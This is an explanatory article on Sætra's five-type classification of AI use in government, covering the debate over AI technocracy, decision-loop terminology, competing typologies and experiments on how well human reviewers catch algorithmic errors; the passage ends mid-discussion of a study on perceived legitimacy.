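# Henrik Skaug Sætra's typology of AI applications in politics

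## Arguments about rule by experts and by AI, up to 2020

*A Typology of AI Applications in Politics* (2021), a book chapter by the Norwegian political scientist Henrik Skaug Sætra, sorts the uses of artificial intelligence in government decision-making into five types by how much of the decision the machine takes over. Sætra worked at Østfold University College when the chapter came out and is now at the University of Oslo.

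The chapter deals with official political settings, meaning decision-making by governments, public agencies and elected bodies, and not with election campaigning or efforts to influence voters. Its background is an old debate about whether experts should govern, and Sætra's attempt a year earlier to work out whether the answer changes when the expert is an AI system.

### Technocracy and the decision loop

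Technocracy is rule by experts in science and technology. In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Sætra (2020) distinguishes it from epistocracy and meritocracy. In an epistocracy, which Plato and John Stuart Mill each proposed in some form, power goes to those who know politics best. In a meritocracy, it goes to those with the greatest mental ability, whatever their subject. An engineer who runs energy policy because she understands power grids is a technocrat, even if she has never studied political history.

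As Sætra uses the term, technocrats work out which policies would lead to a good society and put them into effect, while politicians, or the people directly, decide what a good society would be. But Sætra accepts the Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss's view that technical questions are political too, so he treats handing technical decisions to computers as a transfer of power.

Supporters of technocracy argue that voters and politicians pursue their own interests even when they are supposed to serve the public, that they can take in only so much information, and that democracies can be inefficient and unstable. They also hope that technocracy will produce rational, efficient policy, a prospect that tends to attract support in a crisis. Critics answer that technocrats are also human and bring the biases of their class. Some add that only participation gives a government legitimate authority,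 or that open deliberation produces better decisions than expertise does. The economist Friedrich Hayek held that no small group can ever gather the knowledge that individuals have of their own affairs. Sætra observes that several of these criticisms apply more to humans than to computers, but he concedes that human bias often reappears in algorithms.

How much a machine decides is a separate matter from who ought to rule, and the usual vocabulary for it comes from the debate about military drones. John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), carried that vocabulary over to public administration. The decision loop is the series of steps by which someone prepares, makes and checks a decision. Take a tax office that must choose whom to audit:

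- Human-in-the-loop: software proposes a list of taxpayers, and no audit begins until an official has confirmed it.
- Human-on-the-loop: the software opens audits by itself, while an official watches and can stop any of them.
- Human-out-of-the-loop: the software opens audits, and no official takes part in or oversees the single cases.

Danaher also uses a tax example, but he separates the categories less sharply. In his on-the-loop version, the software issues recommendations, arrest warrants or court summonses, and officials still choose whether to act on them, which is close to having a human in the loop. He warns that officials, whether in or on the loop, may be poorly placed to second-guess software that relies on factors too complex for a person to understand.

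### Two earlier schemes

Sætra's chapter borrows from two existing classifications. One concerns algorithmic governance, the use of algorithms by governments or others to order human action. In *Algorithmic governance*, Katzenbach and Ulbricht (2019) sort such systems into four kinds by their transparency and level of automation.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High transparency | Autonomy-friendly | Licensed |
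| Low transparency | Trust-based | Out-of-control |

A scoring sheet with published criteria that a caseworker fills in by hand would be autonomy-friendly. If a computer applied the same criteria and issued the decisions itself, the system would be licensed. A caseworker who follows a score with undisclosed criteria has to take it on trust. If nobody can understand the score and the computer acts on it without human involvement, the system is out of control in the scheme's sense, however well it performs.

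The other classification comes from Sadowski and Selinger (2014), in *Creating a taxonomic tool for technocracy and applying it to Silicon Valley*, who sort technocracy by the domains where it appears, the means by which it works and the harms it does. The three means are mandates, nudges and technical mediation. Mandates are binding commands, such as a legal deadline for a tax return. Nudges steer a choice without removing it, as when the return arrives already filled in. Technical mediation shapes action through design. For example, an online form that will not submit while a field is empty enforces the requirement without an inspector. Sætra uses the three means, along with Katzenbach and Ulbricht's two dimensions, to describe each of his five types.

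The chapter also relies on Michael Veale and Irina Brass's *Administration by Algorithm?* (2019) for the distinction between systems that augment an official's judgement and systems that automate the decision. Sætra later uses "augment" more narrowly, to mean tutoring the decision maker.

### The case for an AI technocracy

The 2021 chapter refers readers to the 2020 article for a detailed discussion of the ethics. The article is about AI technocracy, a system in which AI makes and carries out policy to pursue goals that humans have set. Sætra deliberately picks an extreme version in which AI governs mainly by mandates, with high automation and low transparency, which places it in Katzenbach and Ulbricht's out-of-control cell. He considers such a remote case because of AI creep, the spread of AI through government in small steps that nobody decided on as a whole.

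He also does not assume that democracy is good. He argues that anyone who does has already judged every alternative to be bad, and he criticizes Sadowski and Selinger for treating technocracy as harmful by definition. He accepts that bias, privacy and the loss of individual freedom are real problems, but leaves them to other papers. He focuses on political harms, the ways in which people might lose power and influence over how they live together.

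The defence has three premises:

1. The first purpose of politics is to find a society's fundamental moral values, and those values are the standard for judging its policies.
2. Society should implement the policies that come out best by that standard.
3. AI is better than humans at finding and enacting the best policies in certain areas of science, engineering and complex social and economic questions.

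From these premises Sætra draws the preliminary conclusion that AI should have the power to discover and enact policy. But the third premise covers only "certain areas", and the conclusion omits this limit. Read strictly, the premises support delegation only in those areas, and somebody still has to decide which areas they are, which looks like a political decision. By 2021 Sætra himself was calling it a controversial assumption that some political questions are merely technical.

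Sætra sets aside engineering questions with a thought experiment called the magical decision box. A society finds a box of unknown origin that takes in goals and constraints and produces decisions. Rigorous tests have shown that its policies clearly outperform those of human experts, and nobody has yet found a major error. But nobody can work out how it reaches its decisions, even afterwards. Sætra asks whether the society should use it.

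Sætra replies that we should accept the box if God had made it. He compares this case with Leibniz's argument that a good and all-knowing God must have created the best possible world, however it looks to the people in it. But companies build AI systems, many of them for profit, and designers leave their own values in the product whether they mean to or not. The thought experiment sets aside much of what makes people hesitate about actual systems, leaving the question of whether the results would be enough if we could be sure of them.

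### Five objections and Sætra's answers

One objection to rule by AI is that people need politics. Aristotle held that humans are political animals, who fulfil their nature by helping to govern themselves. Sætra replies that Aristotle also ranked the philosopher's life above the statesman's, and that most citizens of large democracies hardly take part now. He thinks politics might become easier to join if AI handled policy and public debate turned to fundamental values. He admits that this may fall short of the full participation named in the objection. This is a serious concession, because a citizen who cares about the local hospital gets little from discussing the good society in general.

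*Legitimacy needs participation.* Sætra words this objection as a prediction that people will not regard a government as legitimate unless they participate in it. But he also uses legitimacy to mean the right to rule, and much of his discussion is about whether a dictator who always decided well would have that right. He replies that participation is only one of several theories of what gives a government the right to rule. Hobbes grounded authority in a social contract that secures everyone's safety, and an instrumental view values democracy only so far as it produces good results. Sætra adds that an AI technocracy would make citizens unusually equal, since all would be free to debate values and all would be shut out of policy formation, though a critic could describe this as equal exclusion. The stronger reply is that people can participate in practice. In WeBuildAI, a project for distributing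 donated food, the people affected helped design the algorithm, and it improved both efficiency and the perceived fairness of the outcome.

One objection is that machines lack morality, so computers should make no decision that affects people's lives and wellbeing. Sætra replies that this rule would forbid software that helps to set bail or detect fraud, as well as self-driving cars and even brake assistance. He adds that a machine that cannot be moral cannot be corrupt either, and concludes that people really want someone to hold responsible. His reply defeats the objection as he states it. It is weaker against a narrower rule, such as one that only humans may issue binding commands to other humans, because that rule would not forbid brake assistance.

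One objection to using AI in politics is that nobody can follow its reasoning. Sætra replies that politicians already rely on experts whose calculations they do not understand. He argues that a new tax system should be judged by its expected effects, and that a government can explain a decision by its results. He also claims, more boldly, that AI is already transparent.

*Nobody is accountable.* Ministers answer for their departments because they control them, and they would not control an AI technocrat in the same way. Sætra suggests making the system's producers legally liable or setting up a human council to supervise the machines. But a council that cannot follow the system's reasoning can judge only its results, so this proposal depends on the answer to the previous objection. Danaher argues that human review of algorithms would leave ordinary citizens and judges dependent on specialists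 to explain what the system was doing, and that the specialists would then hold the power.

Sætra attaches three conditions to these answers. Humans must keep control of the goals, either through a slimmed-down representative democracy or through newer forms of mass participation. There must be oversight to detect bias and unintended effects. And there must be a backup, so that people can step in when a system fails or withdraw it if they change their minds. Sætra had a recent example of failure, since the Covid-19 pandemic had disrupted many machine-learning models trained on normal behaviour in early 2020. The backup condition is probably harder to meet than it looks, because a society must keep people who can still do the work it has handed over to AI.

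### Is a system transparent if nobody can follow it?

Sætra makes a bolder claim about transparency: "If nothing is hidden or secret, a decision is by definition transparent." He reasons that we know the methods and the inputs, and only struggle to see how they lead to decisions better than our own. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article. Sætra introduces his case as one of low transparency, and the magical decision box does not meet even his own definition, because nobody knows its method.

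Danaher distinguishes the concern that systems gather and use people's data covertly, which he calls hiddenness, from the concern that people cannot understand how the systems work, which he calls opacity. Full disclosure could resolve the first concern without resolving the second. Danaher thinks opacity matters because it affects legitimacy, in the sense of rightfulness. He argues that public decisions coerce people, and that a procedure that does so is rightful only if they can take part in it and understand it. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, and so threatens the procedure's legitimacy.

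Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to whatever shelf has space. Everyone there knows the system's purpose and roughly how it works, but no worker can find anything without the route the software supplies. Danaher argues that it is not enough for citizens to know that a tax algorithm picks out likely evaders. He thinks they need not understand every detail, but must be able to examine and challenge the factors that count against them.

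Sætra replied to Danaher directly. He wrote that the system he described might improve on the present one without being ideal, and that the change is worth having if efficiency rises while the rest of political life stays as it is. This comparison with the present holds only if a machine is no more opaque than a ministry. A parliamentary committee can summon the ministry's economist, ask for reasons and hear a rival dispute them. Sætra weakens the comparison considerably by granting that human experts can explain themselves in a way computers could not yet manage, and that people might fear machine errors they could neither uncover nor correct.

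Volkov (2025) later argued in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that Danaher oversimplifies. In Volkov's view, opacity destroys legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations owed to the public, and algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be bound by such obligations in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that critics of rule by algorithm need better grounds, not that such rule is legitimate. This gives Sætra only limited help, because his answer on accountability makes humans responsible for the machine, and humans do owe the public reasons.

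On the other side, Timcke (2025) counts sufficient justification among the conditions for the legitimate use of power and argues that black-box systems undermine it. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, comes closest to testing Sætra's definition, by asking who gains when a government discloses the technical details of a model. She argues that the disclosure benefits AI experts, mostly in private companies, who become intermediaries accountable to no one, while citizens gain very little. She discusses a policy that the US State Department announced in March 2025, under which an AI tool reviews foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. The department reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half, and the students received no evidence or grounds. If the department published the phrases that its software weighs most heavily, less would be hidden, but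 the public would still not know why those phrases should justify revoking a visa.

Pamuk's remedy is to justify the whole system in terms the public can understand. The justification covers how the system distributes benefits and burdens, and it appeals to standards set through politics. Sætra's idea of explaining decisions by their results is similar, and neither approach requires citizens to read the code. But Pamuk wants the explanation so that the public can contest the system and hold particular people responsible for it, and a record of good results does not make that possible. Sætra's definition of transparency therefore seems too weak for its role in his argument, though a more demanding version of his appeal to results could still be defensible.

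### The premise that AI makes better policy

Sætra asks readers to accept the third premise, that AI might one day make better policy, for the sake of argument. He says that he does not believe the AI of 2020 could support a full technocracy, and that the paper is "null and void" if the premise never comes true. He also rules out the objection that an AI technocracy would produce worse policies. The article therefore shows at most that the five objections would not be decisive if AI did govern better and the conditions held.

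The evidence Sætra mentions is suggestive but thin. The AI Economist, a system by Stephan Zheng and colleagues (2020), found tax policies that raised productivity and reduced inequality, but only in a simulation. WeBuildAI dealt with a single food-donation service. Chess and Go, which come up repeatedly, have fixed rules and an agreed way to tell who won. Sætra calls his policy examples "limited and hypothetical". Danaher worries about opacity but grants the benefits more readily than many critics do. He wrote that algorithms already predicted better than human experts in some fields and could help understaffed tax agencies find evaders. However, predicting who evades a tax is a much narrower task than deciding what the tax should be.

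Even the magical decision box depends on the assumption that society was able to test it. A city can easily test how well the box runs traffic lights by counting crashes and minutes lost. A pension reform is harder to test because its effects may take decades to appear, the economy changes in the meantime, and the people judging it may never agree on how much hardship for one generation is worth how much security for the next. Sætra would leave that last question to democratic debate about values. Until the debate produces an answer precise enough to measure against, nobody can say whether the box has outperformed the experts.

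## The five types of AI use in Sætra's 2021 chapter

Sætra's chapter came out in November 2021 in Visvizi and Bodziany's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Contexts*, a Springer collection on security, business and governance. Some later works date it to 2022. Sætra wrote it to help people judge the political effects of an AI system before a government introduces the system or once it is running.

Sætra leaves out election influence and superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than any human. He considers systems that use current or near-future machine learning, mostly artificial neural networks, which learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. He assumes that AI is well suited to a range of political problems, including traffic management.

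His table describes each type by the machine's role, the decision loop, transparency and autonomy, and the means of governing:

| Type | AI's role | Decision loop | Transparency | Autonomy | Means of governing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Prepare | Machine-out-of-the-loop | High | Low | Technical mediation |
| Assist | Automate and prepare | Human-in-the-loop | High or low | High | Technical mediation or nudges |
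| Alleviate | Automate | Human-on-the-loop | High or low | High | Technical mediation or nudges |
| Augment | Guide and tutor | Machine-on-the-loop | Low | Low | Technical mediation or nudges |
| Supplant | Decide | Human-out-of-the-loop | Low | High | Mandates or nudges |

Two of the loop terms describe the machine's position rather than the human's. "Machine out of the loop" means that people control the whole decision and consult software as one source among others. When the machine is on the loop, people still decide, but the software guides them.

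### What the machine does in each type

A decision-support system only prepares material for decision makers. A finance ministry might use one to predict the effects of a tax change, or a transport authority might use one to help set congestion tolls. Sætra also mentions estimating the social benefit of banning an unhealthy product. Officials keep full control, so he sees no need to count the machine as part of the loop. He lists technical mediation as the means of governing, presumably because the design of the analysis affects which options officials see.

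An assisting system takes part in the formal process. In Sætra's example, a social service trains a model on its data, and the model sorts applicants by the services they are likely to need. The model may also draft a decision on each claim, but a caseworker must approve the decision. He wrote that such systems were already widespread and that the Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration (NAV) had introduced similar ones.

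The evidence from NAV makes that claim look too strong, at least for machine learning. *Prediksjoner av sykefraværslengde i NAV* (Høgåsen, 2021) examines a NAV tool for predicting the length of sick leave, which was still unfinished at the time of the study. The tool would also do less than Sætra's example, since it would only help an adviser decide whether to call a meeting about someone's sick leave. In September 2021, Lyngstad and Prabhu of NAV's data section were still asking lawyers whether the law allowed the agency to develop and use machine learning (*Maskinlæring i NAV*, 2021). *Digitale vurderinger i Nav* (2024), from the Norwegian research institute Fafo, describes a closer match, in which the assessment of what help a person needs includes digital profiling and ends with a decision by a human adviser.

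In the Alleviate type, the system decides claims without officials' approval, though they still oversee it and answer for what it does. Sætra suggests that such systems could in principle also set bail or issue traffic fines. Some Norwegian cities already vary their speed limits with pollution and congestion, and he thinks AI could set those limits without human help.

Sætra develops Augment the least of the five types and calls his description tentative. It relies on intelligent tutoring systems, which estimate what a learner can do and choose suitable material and teaching methods. An official drafting economic policy could first use one to learn the economics. The software might even build a digital model of the learner and test lessons on it. Sætra accepts that an AI left to optimise freely might make better decisions than the person it teaches, but he sees an advantage in the person's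 decision because a human could explain and defend it.

Sætra would offer this tutoring to citizens as well as officials, which stretches the scope of a chapter about government decision-making. But teaching citizens economics is different from trying to win their votes.

When AI supplants human decision makers, it holds delegated authority and no human takes part in individual decisions. Politicians still choose the goals and core values, much as in the AI technocracy of Sætra's 2020 article. He suggests this use for problems that democracies handle badly, such as climate change, where politicians tend to think short-term, and road networks that cross several districts with competing interests. He points out that a human partner would now only make a chess computer play worse, and suggests the same might be true in parts of politics.

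### The AI Economist

Sætra refers several times to *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), which simulates a small economy in which AI agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. Another AI acts as the government and sets a tax rate for each income bracket. The agents and the government learn at the same time by trial and error. The agents adjust their work to the taxes, and some learn to avoid tax by shifting income between periods. The government adjusts the taxes in response.

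The resulting taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16 percent compared with the Saez framework, a prominent method from economics. They combined a higher top rate with larger net subsidies for low incomes. When Zheng and colleagues tested a learned policy on paid human participants, it roughly matched the Saez taxes on that trade-off and did better on a measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes. Results also varied with the setting. In one layout in the follow-up paper, *The AI Economist* (2021), equality multiplied by productivity was over 12 percent higher than under Saez with four agents and 8.6 percent higher with ten. In a further paper, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), the researchers called their work a proof of concept and did not endorse using its policies in the real world.

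Sætra cites the system under three of his types: under "support" as an example of software that predicts the effects of taxes, under "augment" as a possible source of expert knowledge for a tutoring program, and under "supplant" as a sign that tax policy might one day run without people. The software could be much the same in each case, so his types classify arrangements between people and software, and nobody can assign a product to a type without knowing how an agency will use it.

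### One benefit under all five types

Norway pays a lump-sum grant to mothers who have not earned the right to parental benefit. *Automatisering av saksbehandling av engangsstønad* (Jacobsen, 2019) describes how NAV automated it. About 10,000 people apply each year, and the grant was then 83,140 kroner. Until February 2018, caseworkers assessed every application. The new software checks whether the birth is on record, whether the mother has a right to live in Norway, whether she has already received a grant for the child and whether she applied in time. A mother with a simple case who applies after the birth gets an answer within two minutes. Caseworkers handle what the software cannot, such as reading a due-date certificate or judging whether an applicant belongs to the national insurance scheme.

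The software follows fixed rules and does not learn from data, so it falls outside the machine learning Sætra has in mind, but its division of labour matches the "alleviate" type. He uses benefit claims to explain only "assist" and "alleviate". The other three versions below extend his definitions to the same grant.

- Support: Parliament sets the size of the grant. Software estimates how many infants a larger grant would lift out of poverty, and politicians weigh the estimate against the cost.
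- Assist: Software checks each application and drafts a decision. NAV pays nothing until a caseworker has approved the draft.
- Alleviate: Software approves claims and pays them, while staff look out for errors and can step in.
- Augment: A tutoring program notices that a new caseworker often misjudges applicants who have recently moved to Norway, and sets her practice cases. She decides the real ones herself.
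- Supplant: Parliament sets a budget and the goal that no child should spend its first year in poverty. Software then fixes the amount and the conditions of the grant and pays it out, and nobody reviews the single decisions.

The types do not all concern the same decision. Under assist and alleviate, the software applies an existing rule to one mother. Under support it helps politicians choose the rule, and under supplant it chooses the rule itself. A government could automate every claim without using software to decide the size of the grant, or let software set the grant while clerks handled the claims on paper. Sætra writes that all the types except augment mainly concern practical bureaucratic decisions, but tolls, taxes and climate policy hardly fit that description. His types seem to reflect the importance of the decision as well as the machine's share in it, so an agency that uses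 them would do well to state which decision it means.

### Where the table and the text disagree

Sætra presents the types as a gradual increase in machine autonomy, but augment does not fit this order. It comes fourth, just before supplant, yet it leaves every decision to a human, and he rates its autonomy as low. He does introduce it as a different type of application, aimed at the decision maker rather than the problem to be solved. The scale makes most sense if it runs from support through assist and alleviate to supplant, with augment treated separately.

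Sætra rates the "augment" type as low on transparency, but in the text he recommends it as a way to improve decisions while keeping them transparent. These are compatible if the rating applies to the tutoring software and the text refers to the human's decision. An official may be able to give good reasons for a policy without knowing why the software showed her those reasons rather than others.

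With support he does the reverse, rating it as highly transparent and then listing a lack of transparency among its main potential problems. The two are consistent if the rating describes the decision, which officials make and can explain, while the problem lies in the software's analysis. But the transparency column then has a different meaning from the one that makes sense of his rating for augment. The column could keep a single meaning if support software is usually easy to understand and causes trouble only when it is not. That fits poorly with Sætra's remark that neural networks are the most common approach in the public sector, because people often find their workings hard to follow. "High or low", his rating for assist and alleviate, would have been safer for support too.

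Assist and alleviate have identical ratings and differ only in whether a human must confirm each decision. Assist is rated highly autonomous, even though nothing takes effect without approval, because Sætra took the autonomy column from Katzenbach and Ulbricht, who measured automation. Under either type, the software may do nearly all the work on a case.

The remaining difference matters in law. *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV* (2022), a report on the sick-leave tool, explains that European data-protection rules restrict decisions made without human involvement if they significantly affect a person, and that the involvement must be real. If an overworked adviser accepted every prediction automatically, the tool would in practice move from assist to alleviate. The report also suggests that one tool might fall under both types. A person summoned to the meeting must attend and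 could, in the worst case, lose sick pay for staying away, so software may not be allowed to issue the summons alone. It might be allowed to decide against a meeting, provided the person on sick leave had a real chance to ask for one.

Sætra's treatment of mandates is also puzzling. He says that these binding commands are relevant only when AI supplants humans, but he places automatic traffic fines under "alleviate", and a fine is a command to pay. Perhaps he means that the legislature issues the command and the software only applies it, whereas software that supplants humans would write the command too. This reading works for fines, but less well for his variable speed limits. If software set the limit from hour to hour, it would be deciding what drivers must do, unless a council had fixed the limit for each pollution level in advance.

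### Rival typologies and the trouble with loops

Other researchers were classifying government AI by different criteria at the same time. Hoekstra, van Veenstra and Chideock (2021), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, sorted systems by purpose in *A Typology for Applications of Public Sector AI*. They compared nine earlier typologies and started from one based on 74 Dutch uses of data analytics, an unknown number of which involved AI. Their eight types are tailored services, process optimisation, maintenance, inspection and enforcement, crime investigation, forecasting, knowledge management and policy analysis. They said they had not yet tested the scheme against practice.

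Hoekstra and colleagues would class a fraud detector under inspection and enforcement, whether it passes a list of names to an inspector or stops payments by itself. Sætra would separate those two uses, but he would put the detector that advises an inspector in the same class as software that recommends bridge repairs to an engineer. A ministry keeping a register of its systems could record both the purpose and Sætra's type.

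Straub, Morgan and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in government*, object that Sætra's typology does not mention bias or fairness. The table mentions neither, but the chapter raises bias under several of the types. Their own scheme rates a system on how well it works, how much people know about it, and how far its behaviour departs from accepted standards. The knowledge rating is useful here because it has a separate level for cases where some of the people affected know much more than others, such as when a system's developers understand it but the applicants do not. Sætra's single entry for transparency cannot show this difference.

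Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, question the loop terms. They trace "human in the loop" to 1950s American control engineering, above all to missile fire control. Engineers there treated the operator as a component of the system whose adaptability was both useful and troublesome, and they wanted to replace that component with a mechanical part whenever possible. They also wanted a person to monitor the machine for safety. Anderson and Fort argue that these ideas conflict, because designers keep removing the human component while ethicists rely on the human overseer. Sætra's loop column has some of this ambiguity, since it shows how far an official has moved from the decision but not whether she could still recognise a bad one.

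Authors also use the terms differently. Anderson and Fort found "human in the loop" used both for people who train an algorithm and for any human involvement at all. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI applied it to a human who can intervene in every decision cycle. A NAV employee who could stop any payment but did not have to approve it would be in the loop by that definition and on the loop by Sætra's. So when an agency reports having "a human in the loop", readers cannot tell from the phrase alone which of Sætra's types it uses.

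Anderson and Fort propose rating people by their part in creating the technology. They give one to three points each for how far developers treat a person as irreplaceable, how much that person shapes the system, and how long the contribution lasts. A caseworker would get one point for shaping the system if the software only recorded her clicks, and two if the developers acted on her suggestions. This rating captures a kind of influence that Sætra's table omits. But a caseworker who must approve every grant and one who only watches the payments go out could receive the same rating, although the first has far more power over whether a claim is paid.

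## The risks Sætra attached to each type, and how they have been tested

In his chapter in Visvizi and Bodziany's collection, Sætra lists ethical problems for each of the five types. The problems of "support" carry over to "assist" and "alleviate", where they get worse, and "supplant" raises nearly all of them. "Augment" only partly fits this pattern. Sætra collected no data on these problems, but other researchers have since run experiments on two of his concerns: whether officials really check what the software proposes, and whether citizens accept decisions made with AI.

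### How the harms build up

Sætra sees four problems even with support software, which only prepares material. Officials may not understand how it reached its results, and it may be unclear who is responsible if those results are wrong. The software may also displace human experts, leaving people with a smaller part in the decision, and it may be biased against some groups. For example, if a finance ministry relies on a model that underestimates what a fuel tax costs rural households, ministers still make the decision, but with a wrong figure. After some years, the ministry may have nobody left who could produce a better one.

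For the assist type, Sætra adds the risk that officials rubber-stamp the software's drafts. He worries that a caseworker who approves drafts without working through the cases may miss errors and will not gain the knowledge she would need to explain or improve the decisions.

Under the alleviate type, officials no longer confirm individual decisions, which distances them from the cases and makes bias harder for them to notice. Sætra also lists job losses as a risk here. He could have listed them under assist, since a caseworker who approves drafts can handle more claims than one who writes decisions herself.

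Augment avoids some of this because a person still decides, but the tutoring software needs a detailed model of its pupil. Sætra finds such models, or "thought clones", fascinating but warns that the same profiles could be used to manipulate people. Since he would offer tutoring to citizens too, a government might end up holding a model of how each voter reasons. He suggests using simulations with artificial people who represent nobody in particular, as the AI Economist does. That would work for forecasting a policy's effects but not for tutoring, because a tutor has to adapt to one real person.

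The supplant type challenges democracy itself, because people no longer take part in the decisions. Sætra thinks the messiness of democratic processes may be the best solution for a society that values democracy, even though it can block what some experts would call the optimal policy.

### A worked example of rubber-stamping

The difference between assist and alleviate depends on how well officials review the drafts. In a hypothetical agency, software drafts decisions on 10,000 claims and gets 500 wrong. Under assist, caseworkers check every draft. If they catch 80 percent of the errors, 100 wrong decisions go out, but if they approve almost everything and catch only 20 percent, 400 go out.

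Under alleviate, the software decides all 10,000 claims and auditors check a random 2 percent, or 200. Even if the auditors never make a mistake, they will find only about 10 errors, and about 490 will remain.

Caseworkers can also introduce errors into correct drafts. If they wrongly change 1 percent of the 9,500 correct drafts, as in the last column of the table, they add 95 errors.

| Arrangement | Claims that people check | Wrong decisions left | Wrong decisions left if reviewers also spoil 1% of correct drafts |
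|---|---|---|---|
| Assist, reviewers catch 80% | 10,000 | 100 | 195 |
| Assist, reviewers catch 20% | 10,000 | 400 | 495 |
| Alleviate, perfect audit of a random 2% | 200 | about 490 | about 490 |

When review is weak, assist therefore performs about as well as alleviate, and can do slightly worse, even though people read fifty times as many claims under assist. The audit has a further advantage if the 10 errors share a cause, because the agency can correct the software and reopen similar cases. An agency that wants the benefits of assist has to know what share of errors its reviewers catch, which it could measure by slipping drafts with known errors into their work.

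### How well people catch errors

*Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of AI is Compromised by Political Preferences*, by Dores-Cruz and colleagues, reports the three experiments closest to this example. In them, 5,798 participants made 20 decisions each, or 115,960 in total. The cases imitated real welfare decisions about financial support for locals and immigrants, and the participants had the final say over an algorithm's decisions. They did not reliably correct its errors and sometimes added to them. Their political preferences influenced which kinds of error they made. Clearer instructions and rewards for accuracy both helped, but the participants' error rate stayed above the algorithm's. In the invented agency, an error rate above the algorithm's would mean more than 500 wrong decisions. A trained caseworker with a full file might do better, but these results give an agency no reason to assume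 so.

In an experiment described in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), participants were less likely to adjust a recommendation when its error was large than when it was small, whether the recommendation came from an algorithm or a person. Their adjustments made the final estimates less accurate.

Professional experience does not remove the problem. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. They randomly varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient, and whether it was labelled as coming from a human or an AI. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 teachers took part, and they were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score when they believed an AI had given it. The study concerned grading,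 but an unfairly harsh score resembles a wrongly refused claim for government benefits, which is the error that hurts an applicant most.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) tested 2,784 people and found that they made fewer corrections when they had to type in the right value after flagging an error. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who favoured automation. A bonus payment made no meaningful difference, unlike the accuracy incentives in the welfare experiments. The finding about extra work suggests that an agency could cheaply improve checking by making it as easy to reject a draft as to approve it. Many case systems probably make rejecting harder, since a caseworker who rejects a draft usually has to write a replacement.

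The best evidence on the other side is *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial (N = 4,681) with child protection workers in a US county. Teams of about five people decided which reported families to investigate, often within minutes. For a random set of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted a child's risk of removal into foster care, and they did so in at least 73 percent of those decisions. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 percent, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. With the tool, teams also investigated low-risk Black children less often than without it, though Black children made up only 4 percent of the sample.

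The workers did not simply follow the score. Their notes suggest that it let them pay more attention to facts the software lacked, such as a recent change in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the tool than the algorithm would have done alone. They had to estimate this because letting the algorithm decide by itself was neither legal nor practical.

This tool belongs under support in Sætra's scheme. It gave the team a score but no draft decision that they could approve without scrutiny. The workers also had their own information and had to discuss each case with colleagues. The trial is strong evidence that people and software can complement each other, but much weaker evidence about a caseworker who works alone with a finished draft and an "approve" button.

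Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, offer a way to describe that difference. They separate three arrangements:

- Trivial monitoring: the person can only let the machine's result stand or stop it.
- Endpoint action: the machine hands over at the end, and the person makes one real choice.
- Involved interaction: person and machine pass the work back and forth, and the person's answers change what the machine does next.

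A caseworker who can only accept or block a draft is a trivial monitor in this scheme, even though Sætra's table places her in the loop. Chiodo and colleagues argue that such monitors are especially likely to tire, trust the machine too much and lack the courage to stop it. They may also become scapegoats for a faulty system. Sætra worried that responsibility would be unclear, but a caseworker's signature can also make it look clear while assigning it to someone who had little power over the result. Chiodo and colleagues argue that closer involvement makes the process easier to explain but responsibility harder to assign.

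### AI creep and other slow effects

Much of Sætra's final discussion is about effects that no evaluation of a single system would reveal. One is AI creep, which already worried him in 2020. Digitising a task in one office or automating a service in another attracts little public or academic attention, but together such changes may alter what kind of democracy a country has.

Loss of skills is one reason that automating one task can lead to automating others without anybody planning it. When software takes over a task, people stop practising it and may get worse at related ones. An agency whose caseworkers no longer assess ordinary claims will eventually have few people who can assess the difficult ones or train new staff. It then has a reason to buy software for the difficult claims as well.

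There is little direct evidence for this in government. In Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, a researcher reports from work on highly automated tasks that people get worse at detecting errors over time as they adapt. The effect is strongest when questioning the system seems more trouble than it is worth. If this holds in public agencies, the reviewers who catch 80 percent of errors in the first year may end up catching closer to 20 percent, and the agency would move from assist towards alleviate even though its software and rules had not changed.

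Sætra connects AI creep with a dilemma that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A society can easily control a technology when it is new, but does not yet know what the effects will be. By the time the effects are known, so many activities may depend on the technology that it is very hard to control. For example, a benefits agency could easily cancel a pilot project. Ten years later, after the agency has closed its local offices and its experienced staff have retired, cancelling the system might stop payments.

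Sætra mentions two other effects more briefly. AI works best with large datasets, so governments that rely on it have a motive to collect more information about people, including personality profiles. AI might also widen existing gender gaps in policy-making. Men dominate the technology industry and may design systems that suit men better, deliberately or not, and some groups may be quicker than others to use the new opportunities. Sætra offers no evidence that government AI has widened these gaps.

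### What citizens think of decisions made with AI

Researchers can measure perceived legitimacy, meaning people's belief that a government has the right to rule, but they cannot easily run an experiment on whether it has that right. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, measured perceived legitimacy in a preregistered online experiment with 572 members of a German volunteer panel in April 2019. Everyone read about 250 words on how the European Union distributes its annual budget and saw the same chart of the spending. The text named one of three decision makers, chosen at random: EU politicians alone, AI alone, or politicians who passed what an AI had suggested.

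Participants rated three kinds of legitimacy on five-point scales. For input legitimacy, they rated whether people like them could influence the decision; for throughput legitimacy, whether the process was fair and appropriate; and for output legitimacy, whether the decision would achieve its goals and whether they accepted it.

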